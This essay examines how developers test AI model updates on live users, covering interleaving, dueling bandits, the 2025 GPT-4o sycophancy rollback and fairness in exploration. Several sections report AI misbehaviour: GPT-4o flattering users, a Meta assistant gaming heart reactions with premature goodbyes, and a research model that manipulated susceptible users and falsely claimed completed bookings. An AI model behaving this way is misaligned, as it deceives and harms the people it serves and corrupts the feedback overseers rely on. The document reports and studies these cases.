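| Step | Old ranking's pick | New ranking's pick | Merged list |
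|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

Apartments 1 and 2 form a competing pair, and so do 4 and 6. If the user books apartment 6, the new ranking wins the second pair. A booking of apartment 3 counts for neither ranking, because both picked it at the same step. Each user counts as one vote for whichever ranking won more pairs. Since each ranking has an even chance of going first, people who clicked at random would favour neither on average.

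A/B tests at Airbnb take weeks because most guests travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking. Zhang and colleagues found that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. In one test, the ranking moved a random apartment to the top of the list. Interleaving detected the drop in bookings with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test ran for weeks.

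*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a similar gain, with interleaving 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing across ten experiments. An earlier study, *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (Chapelle et al., 2012), checked interleaving against human judgments of relevance and users' ordinary clicks, using data from two commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers.

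A faster test is useful only if it picks the right version. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving experiments with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankings. The two methods showed an effect in the same direction 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests and bases its final decision on the A/B results.

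In one of the disagreements, a new ranking gave up a little booking appeal to serve a second goal. Bookings didn't change in the A/B test, where each user saw only one ranking. But the new ranking lost badly in the interleaved list, where its apartments appeared next to more attractive ones from the old ranking. Showing two answers together could likewise lead users to reject an answer they would have accepted on its own.

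### Showing one answer and computing the other

Two paragraphs of advice can't be merged the way Airbnb merges two lists, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need merging, called counterfactual evaluation. Each guest sees only one ranking, while the system computes the other in the background. A booking counts for more if the two rankings put the booked apartment in very different positions. The main measure needed about a fifteenth of an A/B test's traffic, and the most sensitive one about a hundredth. Over 30 experiments, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results.

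An assistant's developer could borrow the idea by generating both answers, showing one, and setting aside queries where the two are practically the same. Suppose the answers match in this way on 90% of queries, and users like 70% of them. On the other 10%, users like 70% of A's answers and 50% of B's, so the overall rates are again 70% and 68%. The developer needs about 190 of these differing queries, or about 1,900 queries in total instead of 16,800. About 93 people would get a noticeably worse answer from B, compared with 840 in the full A/B test. The developer would have to generate a second answer that nobody reads and find a reliable way to decide when two answers are the same.

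### Learning from wins alone

With more than two versions, the developer must also decide which pairs to compare. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) framed this as a bandit problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, the system picks two versions, or "arms", and learns only which one the user prefers; it receives no reward for either. This suits things that people find easier to compare than to score, such as the taste of food or the quality of search results.

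Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, starts with a random arm as the champion and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops an arm once the champion is clearly better. If an arm is clearly better than the champion, it becomes the new champion, and the comparisons start again without the old one. The last arm left is the winner. A refined version also drops arms that are merely behind when the champion changes, and its regret grows as slowly as possible, to within a constant factor.

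The proof assumes that the arms have a consistent order, but a group's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of users prefer a brief answer, then a detailed one, then a worked example. Another third prefer the detailed answer, then the example, then the brief answer. The rest prefer the example, then the brief answer, then the detailed one. Two-thirds of users then prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two-thirds prefer the detailed answer to the example, and two-thirds prefer the example to the brief answer.

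Many later algorithms need only a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. This circle has none. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* instead uses the arm that beats the most others. Such an arm always exists, but here all three are tied. The developer would do better to find out who prefers which answer than to pick one as the winner.

### Strong and weak regret

Yue and colleagues define two kinds of regret for duels. Let ε(x, y) be the probability that x beats y, minus one half. The losses from one duel are

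strong regret = ε(best, first arm) + ε(best, second arm)

weak regret = the smaller of those two terms

Suppose the best answer beats A 60% of the time and B 55% of the time. A duel between A and B adds 0.15 to strong regret and 0.05 to weak regret. A duel between the best answer and A adds 0.10 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret, because the user could choose the best answer.

The right measure depends on what users do with the pair. Strong regret applies to an interleaved list, because the user would have been better off with only the best ranking's results. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food-delivery app that suggests restaurants. Weak regret applies there, because a customer whose favourite is on the list loses nothing if the app also lists another.

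Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, keeps weak regret below a fixed limit however many people use the system. An arm's score is its wins minus its losses. In each round, the two highest-scoring arms duel, with ties going to the pair that has just met. With ten arms, the first run of challengers ends with the champion on 9 and every other arm on −1. In the next run, the champion defeats a challenger by winning one more duel than it loses, but a challenger must win eleven more than it loses to replace the champion. A few unlucky votes therefore probably won't remove a good champion, while a bad one keeps losing until it is replaced.

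For N arms, the average number of duels without the best arm is at most

N/(2p − 1)² + pN²/(2p − 1)³

where p is the lowest probability with which the better arm of any pair wins. With ten arms and p = 0.6, the limit is 7,750 duels. With p = 0.51, it is about 6.4 million, so the guarantee means little when the answers are nearly equal. Chen and Frazier use a simpler count here than Yue and colleagues, in which every duel without the best arm costs 1.

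With only two arms, weak regret is always zero, because every duel includes the best one. It would stay zero even if a developer showed everyone two answers forever, so it doesn't count the burden on users of reading both. Chen and Frazier's version for strong regret alternates duels with longer and longer periods in which users see only the leading arm, and its regret grows as ln T.

### What a second answer costs the reader

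Weak regret fits a side-by-side comparison if the user reads both answers and takes the better one. The user then gets an answer at least as good as the baseline's, and the developer learns which answer was better. This is an advantage over an A/B test, where half the users never see the better answer.

The advantage depends on users being able to tell which answer is better. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose answer B. If the question is about the tone of an email, the 40% may have different tastes, and everyone gets what they want. But if the question is which command safely undoes a change, the 40% may have chosen wrongly and then run the worse command. That is only slightly better than choosing at random, which would lead 50% to run it.

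Users also spend time reading the second answer. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds, so the 720 users in the most favourable row of the first table would spend 15 hours on second answers. The equivalent A/B test loses about 170 good answers, so the comparison wastes less of users' time only if a failed answer wastes more than about five minutes. *LLMartini* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing and combining several models' answers, describes doing this by hand as tedious, error-prone and mentally demanding. Users who came for help with a problem may also resent the interruption, as the ChatGPT user who deleted the chat did.

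Many people won't read both answers carefully, so they tend to pick whichever looks better at a glance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people. Participants called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. They could usually pick a favourite but often couldn't tell which model was safer.

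A tie option also reduces the number of users the test needs. In the example with 720 users, 96% like both answers or neither. If these users have to pick one and do so at random, A wins only 51% of the comparisons, and the developer needs about 19,600 users, more than for the A/B test. Real people often slightly prefer one of two good answers, so the true number would probably be lower. But a developer who leaves out the tie option can still lose most of the benefit of the design.

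### Two completions in a code editor

Code completions are short enough to compare in a few seconds. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that shows programmers two completions from different models, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models but collected only 11,604 votes, from 1,642 users. A university review board approved the data collection, and users could stop the extension from saving their code.

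The extension waits for both completions before showing either, so that the faster model gains no advantage. Users therefore had to wait for the slower model, and the delay made them less likely to accept any completion. Chi and colleagues shortened the wait by choosing fast pairs more often, while still covering all the pairings. This cut the median wait to 1.07 seconds, compared with 1.61 seconds when choosing pairs at random. They acknowledge that the extension was still slower than a commercial tool, so the comparison made every user wait slightly longer for every completion.

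They also randomized which model appeared on top. This was essential because users chose the top completion 86% of the time. The median user took 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 to choose the bottom one, so the choice was not just a reflex. Random order stops the bias from favouring a particular model, but each vote is still less informative than it would be without the bias. If being on top adds the same bonus to any completion's Bradley–Terry score, the developer needs about twice as many votes as without the bias, and about four times as many if the analysis ignores position.

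The bonus for appearing on top may differ between models. In early figures from Arena, which hosts the leaderboard, users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions 86.7% of the time when they appeared on top, and Gemini Flash's 85% of the time. At the bottom, the rates were 23.4% and 12.8%. Most of the evidence that people preferred Sonnet therefore came from the minority who looked beyond the top completion.

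Chi and colleagues also found that the rankings depended on the kind of task. Moving from algorithm problems to website and server code substantially changed 31% of the win rates between models, while moving from Python to other languages changed fewer than 7%. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to show which version is better on average, but not which is better for each kind of task.

### Alternating models within a conversation

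Another way to compare two models on one person is to have them take turns in a conversation. The user reads only one answer at a time, and the developer compares reactions to each model's turns. However, each model then has to continue from the other's answers. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) compared conversations written by a single model with conversations in which a different model wrote the last turn. Even this single switch often changed performance measurably on tests of question answering and instruction following. A developer who alternated models would therefore be testing the mixture, and users could react badly to a good model's answer because the other model's earlier answer was confusing.

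Interleaving works better when a task has separate parts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used it to test how persuasively models describe items for sale. Participants saw a set of listings, each described by one of the models, and selected those that interested them. In a second test, they chose between two descriptions of the same listing. The first test is closer to ordinary shopping and doesn't make participants read about the same item twice, but they may select an attractive item despite a dull description. The experimenter therefore has to assign models to items at random and collect enough choices to average out the items' own appeal.

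An assistant could do something similar when a user asks for ten gift ideas or five possible titles, taking about half from each model. For most other requests, the developer could alternate the models between conversations, so that a user gets one model for one task and the other for the next. This removes much of the variation between people but not the variation between their questions, so the test would need more users than one that compares two answers to the same query.

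### Effects that a comparison misses

A preference between two answers doesn't show what happens when someone uses one version for a month. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that the model and the user together determine which prompts the model receives. An assistant that explains its reasoning may lead people to ask harder questions, and one that often fails may lead them to ask only easy ones. A side-by-side comparison gives both models the same prompt, which makes the comparison precise but hides any difference in what people would ask. If users regularly see both versions, the developer also can't tell which one made them more skilled, more dependent or more likely to leave. To find out, the developer has to keep some users on each version for weeks, as in an A/B test with fixed groups.

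A comparison also doesn't help when people prefer something that is bad for them. A student may choose a finished solution over a hint every time and so learn less. Collecting more votes would only make the developer more certain of the preference. Like thumbs-up ratings, votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses, so a new version that 60% of users slightly prefer wins even if the other 40% find it much less useful.

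Small tests are also more likely to miss rare faults, such as an answer that destroys work once in 1,000 uses. An A/B test that gave the new version to 8,400 people would produce about eight such answers on average, while 720 side-by-side comparisons would produce fewer than one. But each person who got one in the A/B test would see no safer answer beside it.

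## Whether live tests detect the harm they cause

Testing a new version on a few users protects everyone else only if the developer can recognize a bad version from the results. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. Those users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them even when they were wrong.

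### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

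Before the launch, the update went through four main kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared test sets | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
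| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against good scores and a favourable A/B test, and launched the update. It has since said that this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) collected some of them. ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, and it praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday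 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### The version called HH

The later New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few. Staff came to call the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's posts confirm that the test looked favourable and tracked usage, but they don't mention HH or say how much daily return counted.

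The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result.

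OpenAI said that it had rolled HH back to an earlier version with more balanced responses. The most important difference in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account is that this version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. They report that OpenAI kept it because it had improved at maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many crises ChatGPT caused. But HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

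### Why a harmful version can win

OpenAI trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups to check whether it was better. If some users reward flattery, the training and the test will both favour a flattering model. Asking users to choose between two responses side by side has the same weakness.

Usage figures can be even more misleading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, someone who talks to the assistant for hours a day during a crisis improves the usage figures.

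Even a developer who counts severe harms separately may not detect an increase. Suppose an old version satisfies 70% of users and severely harms one in 10,000. A new version satisfies 72% but severely harms two in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 users on each version, the new one would, on average, satisfy 200 more people and severely harm one more. But there is a 39% chance that the new version's group would have no more severe cases than the old one's. If the developer combined satisfaction and harm in one score, the new version would still score higher unless one severe harm counted for more than 200 satisfied users.

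For rare outcomes, the number of users needed on each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm with the old and new versions, and 7.85 is the factor for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate doubles, the formula simplifies to about 23.5/p₁.

| Severe harm with the old version | Users needed per version to detect a doubling | Extra cases if 500 million people get the new version |
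|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 23,500 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 235,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 2.4 million | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 24 million | 500 |

A service as large as ChatGPT could run most of these tests, since two groups of 235,000 are less than 0.1% of 500 million users. The harder problem is ethical, because each test would severely harm about 23 or 24 extra people before it produced a reliable result. In every row, the developer would expect about 24 severe cases with the old version and 47 with the new one. A monitoring board could stop the test earlier, but only on weaker evidence.

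Real differences between versions may also be much smaller than a doubling, because many people are in distress for reasons unrelated to the assistant. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. If a new version raised that rate by a tenth, another 56,000 people would show such signs, but a test would need about 2.4 million users per version to detect the rise.

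More users can't make up for a test that is too short. If a delusion usually takes six weeks of daily conversation to develop, a two-week test will miss nearly all such cases. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the size or length of its A/B test.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published a more detailed example of training an assistant to win users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can give the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how heavily this prediction was weighted alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

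| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in every turn. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may want comfort more than accuracy.

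A developer who judged the three versions by hearts alone would have released the aggressive one. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes by reading responses and counting the word, and the loss of helpfulness showed up in the scores of a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. According to the Times, HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going, whereas Meta's aggressive version ended them too readily. Both versions pleased users by the measure their developers were using, so it would be hard to predict what fault a given signal will produce.

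The experiment also raises doubts about using live tests to measure approval. Across ten earlier models, none trained directly to get heart reactions, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in live reactions. If a developer can predict approval that well without testing on users, a live test is more useful for measuring something else.

It also shows that even a large test can reveal little about rare events. With a million prompts per version, the moderate version's 9.7% rise amounted to about 97 extra hearts and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.034). Detecting the same percentage rise in an event ten times rarer would take about ten times as many prompts. Han and colleagues also treat every prompt as independent in their calculation, which probably overstates the certainty, since one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

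### The susceptible 2%

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned of a worse possibility, that a model could learn to give harmful advice only to the users who approve of it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the simulated users approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the model encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognize that 2% from clues in their background and encouraged only them.

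This harm would look like an improvement in an A/B test. If all of the 2% changed from disapproval to approval, overall approval would rise from 68% to 70%, entirely because of people the model had harmed. A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would see about two bad ones. The model and the original did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. In another setting, an assistant with a faulty booking tool learned to claim that it had made bookings when it hadn't. Once the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

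The study shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often real users would cause it, because other language models played the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Training also gives a model far more opportunity to learn such behaviour than an A/B test does. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that accepting or rejecting an update adds only one bit of information. The larger risk comes when a developer trains a model on user feedback and then relies on the same feedback to approve it.

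### Counting flattery instead of crises

Developers don't have to wait for severe harm if they can measure the behaviour that leads to it. One such behaviour is sycophancy, which Anthropic found in 9% of conversations in a 2026 analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance. If an update doubled that rate to 18%, a developer would need about 220 conversations per version to detect the change. Detecting a doubling of a harm that affects one in 10,000 users would take 235,000 users per version.

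The average sycophancy rate still needs to be broken down by topic. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to an extract quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. An update that made the model worse only on these topics might barely change the overall rate if most people asked about something else.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its live tests. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is good evidence that a live test can detect a fault like HH's when the developer looks for it.

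It is weaker evidence about severe harm, because nobody has established how closely sycophancy and crises are linked. A less flattering model may still fail to notice that someone is in danger. Nina Vasan, a Stanford University psychiatrist who helped compare the two models, told the Times that GPT-5 gave much better advice but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said in the system card that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare.

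By June 2026, OpenAI was also using Deployment Simulation, a method that measures a new model's behaviour before any user sees it. OpenAI removes the old model's response from recent conversations, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the replacement for faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for types of fault whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. It would probably have caught HH's flattery, which was obvious in single responses, if someone had told the checker to look for it.

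However, a replay can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). An assistant that sends a billion messages a day could produce 5,000 such faults daily. Like a side-by-side comparison, a replay also can't show how someone might change after weeks of using the new model.

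### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch in an "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

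OpenAI followed through most clearly on the sycophancy tests. In October 2025, it also published new evaluations of sensitive conversations and said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole conversation. These tests address one of GPT-5's remaining weaknesses, but OpenAI made them deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

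The promise to block launches is harder to judge, because the public might never learn of a model that OpenAI held back over its personality. It is also unclear whether the alpha phase ever took place. An investigation by 42 state attorneys general may reveal more. In June 2026, they subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

### What the public noticed

Critics of live testing can argue that the A/B test made matters worse, because without its favourable result OpenAI would have had less reason to overrule the testers who felt that something was off. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) considers overruling those testers the company's biggest mistake. The people in the A/B test also received the sycophantic model before OpenAI knew what was wrong with it, and the results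 gave the company no reason to protect them.

Defenders of live testing can reply that OpenAI measured the wrong things, and that real use still exposed the fault within days. The offline evaluations had also missed it, so abandoning A/B tests would not have helped. One case also cannot show how often testers' doubts are justified, and a developer who blocked every release that felt slightly off might block many good ones.

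The defenders are right about the flattery, which GPT-5's A/B tests measured. But the public launch exposed HH because many people found its flattery ridiculous and posted screenshots. Someone who believed the praise had no reason to complain and might well have given it a thumbs-up. GG had been live for about a month when OpenAI went back to it, and neither its ratings nor public ridicule had led the company to withdraw it.

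Another sign came in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI had the conversations on its servers but was not yet searching them for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A larger or longer A/B test would not have found those users unless OpenAI had also started to look for them.

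## Which users bear the cost

Even if a test detected all the harm it caused, the people who received the bad answers might not be the ones who benefit from the results. Early users take risks for later ones, and one group of users can do most of the exploring for another. People who keep an assistant's default settings also supply data that improves it for those who have opted out.

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raised this concern about systems that automatically experiment on users. They apply three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimizing their risk) and justice (a "fair distribution of risk"). An experiment with willing users and little total risk can still be unjust if the same few people bear most of that risk. Bird and colleagues thought automatic experiments had received too little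 attention, although companies were already trying them on a massive scale.

### Early users and later ones

Developers often give a new version to a few users and then raise the share as the test runs. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) calls this ramp-up and describes it as common. The first users get the new version when the developer knows least about it.

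The burden of exploration is spread more evenly when each test starts on a newly drawn group of users. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests a year and starts each on 1% of users. If it draws a new 1% at random every time, about 37% of users are in none of the early groups and fewer than 2% are in four or more. If it always uses the same 1%, those people are in all 100.

Ordinary regret doesn't depend on who comes first. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, point out that a system can have nearly the lowest possible average regret in the long run even if a sizeable share of its first users got nothing of value. They replace the average reward with a power mean:

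M = ((1/T) Σ mₜ^p)^(1/p)

Here mₜ is the reward that user t can expect before the system picks an answer. With p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worst-treated users count for more. Suppose one user has a 10% chance of a good answer and nine others have an 80% chance. The average is 73%, which is better than giving all ten a 70% chance. With p = −1, M is only 47% for the unequal group, but it is still 70% when all ten are treated equally.

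The lowest achievable regret depends on how strict the developer is. For p from −1 to 1, Sarkar and colleagues found that it grows at the same rate as ordinary regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = −2 and ten arms, it is about 3.2 times ordinary regret, ignoring constants. Their algorithm first looks for an option that is reliably better than nothing, then uses that option once for each risky trial.

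This measure has two limits. It compares users' chances of getting a worse answer rather than the answers they get, so it treats two users as equals if a coin toss decides which of them gets the worse one. It also assumes that no option is harmful on average, which Sarkar and colleagues justify by supposing that someone has already screened the options for safety.

### Two bridges

A large group of users can also change what a small group receives. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with an app that gives driving directions to people who must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the other 5% can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can reach either. The faster bridge is unknown, and the app can choose between the two only for users who can reach both, 0.25% of the total.

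LinUCB, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule for contextual problems, adds a larger margin to the score of the less-used bridge. When everyone uses the app, the top bridge gets far more traffic, so LinUCB tends to send the people with a choice over the bottom one. If only the minority used the app, the bottom bridge would have more traffic, and LinUCB would send them over the top one. The minority's regret then depends on which bridge is really better:

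| Better bridge | Minority regret when everyone uses the app | Minority regret when only the minority does |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Grows like √T | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Bottom | Stays below a fixed limit | Grows like √T |

So extra data from the majority can make the minority's results either worse or better. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can match the better result in both rows, or even come within a factor of it that grows more slowly than √T. In their example, the two bridges' average rewards differ by 1/√T, which is too small to detect reliably in T journeys.

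The small gap also limits the harm. Over 10 million journeys, the gap is 0.03 percentage points, so sending all 25,000 people with a choice the wrong way would lose about eight good journeys. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological because the gap shrinks as the number of users grows. They show that if the gap stays the same, the majority can only help the minority in the long run.

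The problem nearly disappears when users' options vary enough for greedy choice to work well. Raghavan and colleagues prove that a greedy system can then serve the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm learned from everyone or from the minority alone. The bridge example lacks this variety, because a journey over one bridge gives no information about the other.

### Bargaining over who explores

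Baek and Farias found an unfairness that persists as the number of users grows. Suppose an assistant has two groups of users, A and B, and a new style of answer it could show to either. The style is worth 0 on average, but the developer doesn't know this. The best existing answers are worth 0.5 to group A and 0.7 to group B. Individual rewards have a variance of 1 around these averages.

By the Lai–Robbins bound, the system needs about 8 ln T trials to show that the new style is worse than group A's existing answers, and about 4.1 ln T to show that it is worse than group B's. If the groups share their results, 8 ln T trials are enough for both. Each trial loses 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so the total loss is lowest when group A gets every trial.

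An upper-confidence-bound rule produces this result without anyone intending it. When the new style's score rises above 0.5, group A gets a trial, which usually lowers the score, so it almost never reaches the 0.7 at which group B would get a trial. Group B therefore learns from group A's trials while getting almost no trials itself, and group A is no better off than if it had learned alone. Baek and Farias prove that every rule with the lowest possible total regret puts the group whose best option is worst in group A's position.

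They propose dividing the trials as if the groups had bargained over them. A group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that maximizing the product of the gains is the only solution that meets four conditions of fairness, one of which is that groups in identical positions get identical results. If group A takes a share q of the trials, the product is

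(4 − 4q) × (2.86 − 5.6(1 − q))

with each gain measured in multiples of ln T. It is highest when group A takes about 74% of the trials and group B takes 26%.

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead try to minimize the largest loss of any group, and their guarantees hold for a limited number of rounds. In this example, this would split the loss equally. The table gives losses in multiples of ln T.

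| Arrangement | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total loss | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargain | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Smallest possible largest loss | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bargain raises total regret by about 10% in the long run, and raised it by 4.7% in Baek and Farias's simulation of 3,000 rounds.

They define the price of fairness as the share of the groups' combined gain that the bargain gives up. When they decided at random which groups could use which options, the median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with 50. When one group could use every option and the others only two each, the price instead rose with the number of groups, from 33% to 52%. They also applied the method to records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The bargain more than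 tripled the gain of the racial group that had benefited least, from 7.6 to 24.6, and reduced the combined gain by only 0.8%. Most of the loss fell on another group, whose gain dropped from 69.2 to 49.4.

A fair split between groups can still be unfair to individuals. In the long run, the bargain in the example doesn't depend on group size, so if group B had only a tenth of the users, its average user would lose about four times as much as the average user in group A. If the groups split the loss equally, it would be nine times as much.

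The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. A developer might prefer not to collect this information, but *Ethical Bandits*, a marketing paper, shows that a complete ban on sensitive demographic data can lead a system to systematically disadvantage minority customers when space is limited, as in choosing which products to feature.

### Which accounts take part

OpenAI's default for using data in training depends on whether an account is personal or managed by an organization, not on whether the user pays. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI can use conversations on the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans to train its models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". By default, it doesn't train on conversations in Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or on data that passes through its API, which other companies use to build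 on its models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that API customers can choose to share their data.

The opt-out for personal accounts has exceptions. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also use content from sessions in a special-access programme for sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can opt out too, but only for the browser they are using.

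These settings control whose conversations OpenAI learns from but not who receives trial answers, so a user who opts out of training could still be in an A/B test. Paying doesn't exempt people from tests either. OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5 included free and paying users, and the programmer who complained about shorter plans in Claude Code was a paying customer.

Organizations may be able to avoid some of a new model's early faults. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, members of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can use the model GPT-6.1 Terra only if they have permission. An administrator could wait a few weeks to grant it, while people with personal accounts discover the model's problems. OpenAI doesn't describe the control as protection from experiments, and it is unclear how many administrators use it that way.

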